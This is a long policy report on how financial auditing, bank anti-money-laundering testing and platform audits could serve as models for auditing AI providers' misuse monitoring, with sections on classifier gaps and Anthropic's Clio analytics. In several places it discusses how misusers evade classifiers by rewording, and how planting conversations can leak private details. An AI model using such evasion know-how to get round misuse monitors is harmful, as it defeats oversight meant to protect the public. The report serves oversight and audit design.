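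An AI auditor could follow one flagged conversation from the classifier's score to the reviewer's queue, the decision and the monthly count of bans. Auditors often make useful discoveries by asking about other cases. A reviewer might mention that she dismisses conversations in languages she can't read, or that she asks a manager before banning a large customer, though neither practice is in the written policy.

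When auditors move on to testing many cases, the direction of the test determines which errors they can find. Suppose a provider's dashboard shows 12,400 flagged conversations for March. An auditor who picks 50 of them and looks for the stored conversation behind each could discover that the provider had counted some twice. To find alerts that never reached the dashboard, the auditor has to pick 50 alerts from the classifiers' raw output and look for them on the dashboard. A provider may want a high number to look vigilant or a low one to make misuse look rare, so the auditor should test in both directions.

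The auditor also can't assume that the dashboard's total is correct. The PCAOB requires auditors who use company-produced information to test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls over them. They must also consider whether the information is detailed enough for their purpose. *PCAOB Wants Greater Auditor Scrutiny of Company-Produced Information* (2024) reports that 17% of the deficiencies PCAOB inspectors identified in their 2021 and 2022 inspections involved insufficient testing of such information or of the controls over it.

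This requirement is even more important for monitoring, because the auditor draws a random sample from a list that is itself a report made by the company. Suppose a provider has 9,990,000 unflagged conversations, but the safety team's query leaves out 990,000 voice conversations by mistake. The auditor could sample the remaining 9,000,000 perfectly and still learn nothing about misuse by voice. To catch the mistake, the auditor would read the query, run it again and compare the total with the servers' own count.

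Information from outside sources can also change before the company passes it to auditors. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to evaluate such information when they receive it in electronic form. They must understand where it came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company altered it or the controls over that handling. An auditor examining an AI provider should do the same if the provider supplies a cloud company's traffic log as a spreadsheet.

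### Which failures are serious?

A control can pass without working every time. Under PCAOB standards, the most serious finding is a material weakness, which is a fault or combination of faults that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go uncorrected. An auditor can find a material weakness even if no such error has happened. If there is even one, the auditor must conclude that internal control is not effective.

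By the same reasoning, an AI auditor could report a serious weakness if nobody answered alerts at weekends, even if every incident so far had happened on a weekday. A provider with no known incidents would not automatically pass either. The PCAOB requires financial auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts.

Auditors of AI providers would find one shortcut from financial auditing dangerous to copy. If a fully automated control passed last year's test and nobody has changed it, the PCAOB lets the auditor rely on it without repeating the test, provided that the controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. This makes sense for software that matches invoices to orders, but a classifier can get worse without any change to its code, because misusers learn new wording. Auditors would have to test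 the classifier again in every audit. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them, and this practice suits classifiers much better.

### Signed statements and other people's expertise

Before issuing an opinion on internal control, the auditor asks managers to sign a letter accepting responsibility for the controls and stating that they have disclosed every deficiency they found. In an audit of the accounts, managers also state that they have made all financial records available. The PCAOB's *AI 28 ARM Amendment* ("AI" here means auditing interpretation) notes that no materiality limit applies to that statement, so managers can't withhold a record on the grounds that they consider it minor.

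An AI provider's managers could state in such a letter that they had disclosed every unmonitored product, every known incident and every internal estimate of recall. An archived PCAOB standard treats such statements as evidence, but not as a substitute for the auditor's own tests. They are probably useful mainly because they make concealment riskier. An executive might keep quiet about an embarrassing internal study, yet hesitate to sign a statement that no such study exists. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment*, the auditor can't give a clean opinion if management refuses to sign, and will ordinarily give no opinion or resign.

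Auditors also rely on specialists for matters outside accounting, such as the size of an oil field or the cost of future pensions. When the specialist works for the company, the PCAOB requires the auditor to assess the specialist's skill and how much the company can influence the result. The auditor must also test the company data the specialist used and evaluate the specialist's assumptions and methods.

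Suppose a provider's data scientist estimates that its classifiers have 92% recall, because they flag 460 of 500 known harmful conversations. An auditor would ask where the 500 came from. If most came from the provider's case files, the classifiers had already flagged them, and the estimate is circular. Few accountants would spot this, so the audit team would need its own machine-learning specialist. The PCAOB tells auditors not to use tests of controls done by people with low objectivity, however competent they are. That would presumably rule out tests done by the engineer who built the classifiers.

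### When a company refuses access

An audit of accounts can end in four ways, which the PCAOB's *AS 3105* distinguishes and which would translate to monitoring roughly as follows:

- an unqualified opinion, often called a clean one, if the monitoring meets the criteria in all important respects;
- a qualified opinion, if it does so except in one area, such as appeals;
- an adverse opinion, if it does not meet them;
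- a disclaimer, if the auditor lacks the evidence for any opinion.

Suppose a provider lets the auditor examine its logs and classifiers but withholds the reviewers' notes on police referrals, citing users' privacy. The auditor may not just leave referrals out. If the remaining evidence still supports an opinion, the auditor could qualify it, but the PCAOB requires the qualification to concern the possible effects of the missing evidence. The opinion could make an exception for "any failures to refer dangerous users that we might have found in the notes," but not for "our limited access to the notes." When the company imposes a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

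The rules for audits of internal control are stricter. The PCAOB allows auditors to give an opinion only if nobody has restricted their work. Otherwise, they must disclaim an opinion or withdraw. If AI auditors adopted this rule, a provider could not get a mostly favourable report by withholding its worst records.

Deleted records are harder to deal with. Under the PCAOB's rules on uncertain matters, such as the outcome of a lawsuit, an audit has a scope limitation if the company's retention policy makes evidence unavailable. Zero-retention contracts would constantly create such limitations at an AI provider. But the PCAOB also lets an auditor report on the balance sheet alone, if access to the information behind it is unrestricted. An auditor of an AI provider could similarly give an opinion on stored traffic only. The share of traffic excluded should then appear beside the opinion, because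 a reader who missed it would think the auditor had checked everything.

### SOC 2 reports

Many businesses that buy AI services already ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's security controls against criteria set by the AICPA. The company can also include other controls, such as those for privacy and availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and their results.

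The PCAOB makes the same distinction for reports on outside companies that process a client's financial data. If such a report includes no tests of how the controls operated, it provides no evidence that they operated effectively.

A Type 1 report could not reveal that the hypothetical ban-matching program broke down for nine days in March. For a Type 2 report covering the whole year, an auditor who checked 25 randomly chosen days would have about a 48% chance of picking at least one of those nine, and an auditor who checked 60 would have about an 80% chance. Readers of a Type 2 report should therefore look at how many items the auditor tested.

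An audit of internal control under the PCAOB's rules falls between the two types. The auditor needs evidence that the controls have worked for a sufficient time, but the opinion applies to the end of the year. If the company replaced a bad control early enough for the auditor to test the new one, the auditor doesn't have to test the old one for that opinion. This is reasonable when the aim is reliable year-end accounts. For monitoring, a Type 2 report is the better model, because a user whose misuse the provider missed in March may have done the damage by April.

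A SOC 2 report mainly concerns the protection of systems and data, so a clean one does not show that a provider detects misuse. A provider could pass without a single classifier for violent threats. Some controls also work only if customers run controls of their own. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* describes an audit firm whose client used a vendor to process revenue. The firm tested controls over the vendor's data but not the controls that the vendor had told the client to run. A report on OpenAI's monitoring would have the same gap if nobody checked how enterprise customers handled the alerts sent to them.

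### How far does the comparison hold?

Financial auditors have advantages that someone auditing an AI provider's monitoring would lack. Accounting standards largely settle how a company should record a sale or a lease. Under double-entry bookkeeping, the company records every transaction in at least two accounts, so an extra $5 million in cash has to match a change in another account. Outsiders also hold matching records, so the auditor can, for example, ask a bank to confirm a balance.

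Harmful use has no agreed definition, and Farley and Lansang (2025) point out in *AI Auditing* that AI auditing has no universally accepted standards. They still favour mandatory audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. But standards alone would not give these auditors the cross-checks that financial auditors have. When a classifier overlooks a fraudster, the mistake creates no discrepancy in the totals, and the auditor can't write to the fraudster for confirmation.

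Some financial audit checks have partial equivalents in AI monitoring. The number of conversations recorded by the servers should match the number recorded by the classifiers, somewhat like the two sides of a ledger. Police forces could confirm the referrals that OpenAI reports, and large customers that keep their own logs could confirm how much traffic they sent. These checks help auditors assess coverage and escalation, but they can't reveal harmful conversations that the monitoring examined but failed to flag.

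Defenders of the comparison can reply that an audit of controls needs less of this than an audit of balances. An auditor can establish that the classifiers received all the traffic, that a second person approved every rule change and that reviewers opened urgent cases within a day, without knowing how much misuse exists. SOC 2 auditors already test a company's defences without counting every attempted break-in.

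This is convincing for logging, access and response times, but much less so for detection. The PCAOB has auditors judge a control by whether it can prevent or detect errors that matter, which requires knowing what an error is. Its rules also require anyone auditing a public company's internal control to audit the company's accounts. If the auditor finds a significant error in the accounts that the controls would have missed, it suggests a material weakness in those controls. An audit of monitoring would need random samples and planted cases to show what the monitoring misses.

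Financial auditors also examine figures that no outsider can confirm, such as a bank's estimate of how many of its loans will go bad. Experts may disagree about the estimate, but auditors test the data, assumptions and method behind it and give an opinion. They could treat an estimate of recall the same way, with the definition of harm stated as one of the assumptions.

Materiality is harder to apply to AI monitoring. Accountants can add up errors in dollars and compare the total with profits, although the PCAOB expects them to consider an error's significance as well as its size. Nobody can sensibly add a thousand spam campaigns that monitoring missed to one shooting that it missed, so an auditor of an AI provider would need a separate threshold for each type of harm. On most of these points, AI monitoring is more like a bank's monitoring for money laundering than like its accounts, since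 money launderers, like people who misuse AI, don't answer auditors' letters.

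## What happened when monitoring systems were audited in banking and on online platforms?

American banks have to search their customers' transactions for money laundering, and someone independent has to test how well they do it. Like AI providers, banks have no list of the cases they missed. According to the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners follow, no bank can in practice detect and report every illicit transaction. Examiners therefore concentrate on whether its procedures for finding them are sound. (The FFIEC is a council of federal banking regulators, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law against money laundering.)

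### How testers examine a bank's monitoring

A bank's software checks transactions against rules called scenarios, such as "more than $10,000 in cash within five days". A match produces an alert, which an analyst reviews. If the activity looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, the financial-crimes bureau of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days.

The law also requires banks to have this machinery independently tested. Under the FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, examiners check that the testers had no part in the work they tested and reported directly to the board or a committee made up mainly of outside directors. Examiners also consider whether the testers looked at three parts of the monitoring:

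- the data feeds, to see whether the information reaching the software is complete and accurate;
- the scenarios, to see whether they suit the bank's customers, products and locations;
- the alerts, to see how staff investigate them and decide whether to file a report.

No regulation specifies what a bank's independent test must contain or how often it must be done, though the FFIEC gives every 12 to 18 months as an example.

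A filter can work as designed and still miss the money laundering it is meant to catch. The FFIEC describes one that catches only daily cash transactions above $10,000. Banks must already report cash transactions of that size to the government, so launderers commonly deposit slightly less, and the filter misses those deposits. The FFIEC expects banks to look for such gaps before switching a filter on and to keep testing it afterwards.

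Testers usually check a threshold by looking at cases on both sides of it, which Open Exam Prep's study guide *Model Risk Management and Tuning* calls above-the-line and below-the-line testing. Suppose a bank's monitoring system sends an alert when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in five days. The tester first reads 150 alerts from just above the threshold. If only three deserved a report, the threshold may be too low and analysts are wasting their time. The tester then reads the records of customers who deposited slightly less and set off no alert, and estimates how many reports the bank is missing. Without this second check, a bank could raise its threshold to clear a backlog and never learn what suspicious activity it was missing as a result. An AI auditor could run a similar check on conversations that score just below a classifier's cut-off.

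Neither half helps with transactions that never pass through a scenario, so testers have to check the data feeds as well.

Banks also need controls over who can change the rules. The FFIEC expects them to restrict access to the monitoring system and generally to have the compliance officer or senior management approve changes. *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation*, from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, says banks should first test proposed changes on sample or historical data, and the people who validate the system should have no stake in whether it passes.

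Examiners are more forgiving about individual decisions. The FFIEC calls the decision to file a report inherently subjective and wants banks to write down their reasons, even when they don't file. Examiners shouldn't criticise a bank that followed a sound process and decided against a report, unless the failure to file was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. A similar rule for AI providers would protect a reviewer who applied sensible criteria to a violent conversation and got it wrong, as long as the provider had the reasons on file.

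### Secret from the public, open to the examiner

A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has reported them. It also can't reveal that it hasn't filed a report, because if banks could deny filing when they hadn't, people could infer from a bank's silence that it had. If a private litigant subpoenas a report, the bank must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN.

The same secrecy doesn't apply to the authorities. The bank must keep each report and its supporting documents for five years, and FinCEN, the police and banking regulators can get the documents on request, without a court order. Federal law also protects banks and their staff from civil liability for reporting a customer.

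AI providers often cite the sensitivity of their records as a reason not to show them to outsiders. Bank records are at least as sensitive, and examiners routinely read them. But the public has to rely on those examiners, and the biggest recent American case suggests that a known problem can last a long time when examiners are the only outsiders looking.

### TD Bank left out 92% of its transactions

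In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. The bank and its US parent agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties and accept an independent monitor, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

The bank admitted the facts set out in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its automated monitoring failed to examine 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. This happened because the bank had chosen to exclude entire types of transaction, including most cheques, transfers between TD accounts and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries wages and household bills.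 Many, but not all, of these payments were low-risk.

The two percentages imply that the monitored transactions averaged about $5,000 and the unmonitored ones about $1,250. TD could therefore have said that the same system covered 8% of its activity by number of transactions or 26% by value. An AI provider could similarly choose to count conversations, accounts or tokens, so an auditor should choose the unit before asking what share is monitored.

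TD Bank began narrowing its monitoring in 2008 and never systematically reviewed that decision. In 2012 it raised its own rating of the risk from ACH transfers to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed monitoring scenarios that would have closed the gap, but an executive rejected them. Staff raised the issue again in 2019 and 2020, without success.

The monitoring that remained got weaker too. In about 2011 the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. From at least 2014 until then, the bank added no scenarios and removed at least nine. Executives wanted each department's budget to stay flat from year to year, and fewer alerts cost less to review.

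TD could truthfully say that it monitored Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, even though its monitoring could catch almost nothing. The bank began offering Zelle in April 2017. In August 2020 it added Zelle payments to two existing "scenarios", rules that sent an alert when a customer exceeded $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. But customers could move only $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so the scenarios captured activity that, in the Department of Justice's words, "effectively could not occur through Zelle". In July 2021 the bank's executives told their regulator that they had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

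The alarm could hardly ever go off, but an examiner would have discovered this only by comparing its threshold with the payment cap or by sending test payments through. Asking for the policy and the scenarios would have shown that a policy and two scenarios existed.

TD had also largely stopped testing activity that fell below its monitoring thresholds. In 2018 another US bank settled with the Department of Justice, partly because it had abandoned such tests. A senior TD executive assured an internal committee that TD tested below the threshold "for each one of our scenarios", but from 2018 to 2022 it did threshold testing on one of about 40 scenarios.

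### The reviewers were right, and little changed

TD's internal auditors, its consultants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had criticised the bank's monitoring for years.

| Year | Reviewer | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | OCC | The bank needed procedures for creating new scenarios | Internal audit found the same gap in 2020 |
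| 2015 | OCC | High-risk customers needed stronger monitoring | The bank said in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing this, but never introduced it |
| 2018 | Internal audit | Scenarios for high-risk countries used an outdated list | The list still omitted countries such as Jamaica in late 2023 |
| 2018 | OCC | Late technology projects were behind nearly all the open problems | Executives postponed more projects in 2019 to save money |
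| 2019 | Consultant | Outdated settings produced too many alerts for staff to focus on serious cases | No substantive change until late 2022 |
| 2020 | Internal audit | Some scenario reviews had been outstanding since 2017 | Still unresolved a year later |

These findings were accurate, but they mostly concerned scenarios and delays. The Department of Justice describes no finding by the reviewers that most transactions bypassed the scenarios. It credits the bank's own staff with raising that gap.

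In its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), FinCEN called the bank's independent testing ineffective and found that it had failed to test coverage properly, which left trillions of dollars unmonitored. When internal auditors tested how the bank assessed its money-laundering risk, they checked only that controls existed, not whether staff used them appropriately. Auditors also tested the handling of physical cash several times, but gave the anti-money-laundering side only a limited look.

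FinCEN added that the reports to the board's audit committee generally failed to highlight findings about money laundering. The Department of Justice, however, said that the boards learned of internal audit's findings and the plans to fix them. Both accounts could be true if the findings were in the board papers but easy to overlook. TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements, so FinCEN's criticisms of the testing are the regulator's view. The OCC (2024) also listed independent testing among the bank's deficiencies, which TD neither admitted nor denied.

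Criminals noticed the weakness. Da Ying Sze, who moved about $474 million through TD with his associates, tried many banks and said that TD had by far the most permissive procedures. He sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a day, and he gave branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards so that they would keep processing his transactions. That criminals sought out weak monitoring is one reason to doubt any estimate that assumes unmonitored traffic is as clean as monitored traffic.

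Throughout 2020, a TD executive received regular reports on cash and bank cheques that singled out companies in Sze's network. She was the only recipient, but she told investigators that she hadn't read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too.

FinCEN announced that, as part of the settlement, an independent consultant must search TD's old transactions for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported. This could eventually give a rough measure of what the monitoring missed. OpenAI has similarly promised to reapply its new police-referral criteria to old cases, but TD's consultant is independent and works under a monitor, and the search can include activity that never set off an alert.

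### PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective

TD's testers at least looked at whether the bank met its legal duties. But Facebook had a large part in deciding what its outside assessor would measure.

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC judged the company's protection of user data adequate, as Renda reported for Courthouse News. PwC wrote that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment through a freedom-of-information request.

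By the time PwC wrote this, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. The data came from an outside developer whose personality quiz collected information about the people who took it and their friends. A privacy programme should control what data developers can take.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, blames the type of audit that Facebook and Google chose, an attestation. In this type of audit, managers first make formal statements, called management's assertions, about their own controls and select the criteria for judging them. The assessor then looks for evidence that supports the assertions. The released version of the report (PwC, 2018) has a section headed "Management's Assertion", followed by a summary of interviews.

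Gray points out that the assessment can be circular, with the assessor certifying a programme because its managers assert that it is reasonable. She quotes a security expert who compared this to an athlete designing his own high-jump bar and having someone certify that he had cleared it.

Suppose Facebook's managers had asserted, "We have a process for managing the privacy risks of outside developers." The assessor could have read the policy, interviewed the staff who applied it and inspected some completed review forms without finding a fault. The assessor could still have missed the quiz, having had no reason to follow one user's data from her profile, through her friend's quiz app, to the developer's server.

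Gray considers a map of such data flows the key part of most privacy audits, but she found no sign of one in the redacted reports. She argues that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems a company has overlooked or failed to explain, so an assessor who starts from the company's own assertions will rarely find those problems.

Two features of the system made this easier. An assessed company could change the standard between assessments, as Facebook did, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. Assessors also needed only a "reasonable basis" for their conclusions, so written policies often counted as evidence. For example, another expert whom Gray quotes says that a weak assessment confirms that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while in a proper audit the auditor tries to create an account with a weak one.

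Gray published her paper as a work in progress, without access to the redacted passages or the contracts that defined the assessors' work. She had worked at the FTC and later joined DuckDuckGo, according to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, and DuckDuckGo competes with Google in search. PwC could also fairly reply that no audit guarantees that nothing went wrong. Another copy of its report, PwC (2018), states that the report was restricted to Facebook's management and the FTC, so the public was never supposed to rely on it. But the FTC was supposed to rely on it, and in 2012 the agency had told a commenter that the assessments would be an effective way to monitor Facebook.

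PwC's next assessment, which covered the two years to February 2019, instead found that Facebook had not effectively implemented the required safeguards, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The FTC fined the company $5 billion that July for the same failing. PwC could therefore reach a critical conclusion under the same order, but it did so only after journalists and regulators had made the weakness widely known, so the assessment added little.

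Under a new 20-year order, the FTC approves Facebook's privacy assessor, who must identify gaps in the company's privacy programme, according to *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021). Protti, who was Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, wrote that the order had already improved virtually every aspect of Facebook's approach to privacy. The new assessor, Protiviti, reported "gaps and weaknesses", but Facebook and the FTC blacked out the specifics before releasing the report, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. The public therefore still can't tell which controls failed, although the FTC now gets a more useful document.

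### Europe puts the criteria in law

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires each "very large" online platform or search engine to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit must cover the company's duties under the Act, so the company cannot choose the subject itself. These duties include explaining content-moderation decisions to users, handling their complaints, and assessing and reducing the wider risks its service creates.

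The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral or written questions. It may not hamper or unduly influence the audit. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and the fee can't depend on the result. The European Commission's detailed rules require "reasonable assurance", the high but not absolute level of confidence that an audit of company accounts aims for.

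An auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion on one of the platform's duties, they have to explain why in the report. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The platform must also publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

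This fixes much of what went wrong at Facebook, but some of the duties are vague. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify. An auditor can count how many complaints a platform answered on time. But to judge whether its measures against a risk such as election manipulation are effective, the auditor needs a definition of harm and an estimate of what the moderators missed, and Article 37 provides neither.

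These audits cover an AI chatbot or AI search service only if the Commission has designated it as very large or if it is part of a designated service, as AI-written answers in Google Search are. The threshold for designation is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model that businesses reach only through an API would probably not be covered, however many people it served indirectly. An audit of a designated chatbot would assess compliance with the Act's own duties, so it would consider the provider's monitoring for malware or weapons research mainly as a measure against risks the provider had identified.

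### Who decides what gets tested?

The failures at TD and Facebook had the same cause. Testers checked whether each existing control was in order, but the harm was happening where no control existed. At TD, ACH transfers had no scenarios to test, and at Facebook, there may well have been no assertion covering the friends of people who took the quiz. An auditor of an AI provider would avoid this by starting with a complete list of the ways people use the models and asking, for each one, what would happen if somebody misused it.

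That requires the auditor, or a regulator, to control the scope. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the approaches a company has already chosen. The Illinois audits will judge each company largely against its own framework, so in this respect they are closer to Facebook's assessments than to audits under Article 37.

The OCC (2025) tells its examiners that they may rely on a bank's own audit for some subjects and not for others. For example, if an audit tested the reporting of large cash transactions thoroughly but covered the monitoring of suspicious activity too thinly, the examiner should use the first part and redo the second. Someone reading a favourable report on an AI provider could likewise accept its conclusion on appeals, for instance, but ignore its conclusion on detection if the auditor had checked detection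 only by reading the policy.

At TD, reviewers repeatedly found real problems and management repeatedly promised to deal with them, so a good audit scope would not have been enough. The OCC could compel the bank to act, but used this power forcefully only after a criminal investigation was under way. An AI auditor will usually have no such power, but it can check whether last year's findings have been resolved and publish the results. TD's internal auditors did check in 2021 and found that all their 2020 findings on the scenarios were still open, but the public did not learn this until prosecutors disclosed it three years later.

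## How could restricted safety analytics be shown to outside auditors?

An outside auditor usually needs an AI provider's agreement to see its records, whereas bank examiners can demand a customer's file. Even a provider that wants the audit has reasons to hold some records back. Conversations can contain customers' medical problems, business plans and confessions. A competitor could learn from usage figures which products are growing and who uses them. A precise account of the detection rules would help people avoid triggering them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in enough detail to include the wording of the tool's prompts. But it omits the number of groups the tool sorts conversations into, because an abuser could use that number to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

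A duty of confidentiality like the one financial auditors have protects trade secrets and detection rules fairly well, because showing them to an auditor does harm only if the auditor leaks them. It protects users' privacy less well, because someone who told a chatbot about an abortion may object to any stranger reading the conversation, even one who never repeats it.

### The providers' case for limits

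The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the providers' side of the argument. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wants outside assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and to prove that they can protect sensitive material before they get any. It warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help someone exploit weaknesses in those safeguards. Repeating a company's tests may also be infeasible if that would reveal secret techniques, or if the company can't share the infrastructure securely.

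Most of this is reasonable, but the Forum was writing about tests of models and their safeguards, and explicitly excluded broader auditing. It also concedes that documents show how a company intended a safeguard to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. The "minimum" for an auditor checking whether monitoring operated all year is therefore large, since it includes logs and case files.

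It is harder to settle who decides what an auditor needs to see. TD Bank could have argued that its regulator needed only the list of monitoring scenarios, which would not have shown that 92% of transactions bypassed them. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. This suggests that the debate should be about the terms of access for each type of record, rather than whether to allow access at all.

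### How Clio summarises conversations

Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights, lets staff study patterns across millions of conversations without reading them. Take a nurse who asks Claude to help her write a complaint about her manager at a named clinic in a small village. Her conversation would go through these steps:

1. **Extraction.** A small Claude model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, in which language, and how concerning the exchange was on a scale of 1 to 5. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so it might write "The user asked for help writing a complaint about a manager."
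2. **Clustering.** Another model converts that sentence into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups sentences whose numbers are close together.
3. **Minimum sizes.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summaries.** A larger Claude model reads 50 sentences from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to omit private details.
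5. **Privacy check.** A model scores each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information.

Clio then arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts browse on a map. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, which is cheap enough to do for an auditor.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it was right 84% of the time. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to the test data, because Claude did not readily write some of it and several categories overlapped. Still, the 84% figure would matter most to an auditor of monitoring. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's one-sentence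 summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests.

The privacy test followed 5,000 real conversations through the steps. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. After extraction the share was about 1.5%, and no final description scored below 4. The judge was a model that had been right on 98% of a deliberately difficult set of examples. Because it errs on 2% of hard cases, it can't measure a rate of 1.5% very precisely, but the fall from 10% is too large to be explained by its errors.

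In *CLIOPATRA*, a later outside study, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from some of the artificial conversations they had placed in it. They recovered details from far fewer when the copy processed more conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible such an attack would be in practice. It also listed protections it was exploring, including better filtering. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these protections will be enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

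### Who can see Clio's results?

Anthropic runs Clio in two ways. In research use, staff see only the group descriptions and counts. In safety use, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts because they may have to ban somebody. Tamkin and colleagues say only a few staff can see these results. An auditor of monitoring would mostly want the safety version, which has weaker privacy protection.

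One of its uses comes close to an audit test. Anthropic had Claude score a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average score in each group of conversations with the share that its safety classifiers had flagged. The classifiers were probably missing concerning conversations in groups with high scores but few flags. The classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a group asking for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexual material, and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

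Such a table would show an outside auditor where to start reading. It would not give a trustworthy recall figure, because the score used as ground truth came from Claude, and the classifiers are also versions of Claude.

In 2026 outsiders got access only to the research version of the analytics. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received descriptions and counts, but not the conversations themselves. Their contracts let Anthropic review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. They were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

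The pilot's studies covered how people work with AI, how they feel while using it, and how much time it saves programmers. None of them audited the monitoring, and some of the pilot's terms would have made such an audit difficult. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the data excluded business and API customers. Anthropic staff read every group description before releasing it and had the final say on what to share. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. They left in most descriptions of misuse but took out those that described how users had got around the safeguards. That rule is sensible for data that anyone can download, but it withholds the groups that would be most important to an auditor of monitoring.

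The pilot also showed that badly worded questions can easily produce misleading results. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic withdrew all the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected faulty wording. Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

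Anthropic advises strongly against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. The prompts favour titles that describe harmful behaviour, so a group's name can suggest more harm than its typical member involves. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. The company recommends counting with fixed categories that include a "nothing notable" option.

Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The test assumed an attacker who works only from published results. In its appendix, Anthropic argues that attackers could plant conversations to influence those results, but that doing so is far too difficult for the reward. Annamalai and colleagues consider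 the test too weak, because outside access and published results give malicious researchers or their acquaintances the means and a motive to plant conversations. This disagreement matters less for an audit than for publication, because an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement is a much smaller threat than the general public.

### Why totals can't show how one case was handled

Two hypothetical providers each review 1,000 accounts for violent threats in a year, refer 100 to the police and dismiss the other 900. Reviewers at the first refer the 100 most dangerous users, while tired reviewers at the second refer every tenth case. Clio would give the same counts for both providers, and quite possibly the same descriptions.

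Minimum group sizes make this worse because they are designed to hide single cases, even extraordinary ones. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, "such as a single example of extreme misuse", and that it can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Every conversation on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account could have gone into a large group about violent fiction or firearms. Someone has to read the file to find out why OpenAI's reviewers decided as they did in June 2025.

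### Reading the records under supervision

The most direct way is to let auditors read the records on the company's premises, which the Illinois law allows companies to require. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes a "clean room" for this. The auditor works on a computer with no outside connection, clipboard, external drive or screen capture, and the system logs everything the auditor does. For the most sensitive material, the auditor must work in a secure room at headquarters.

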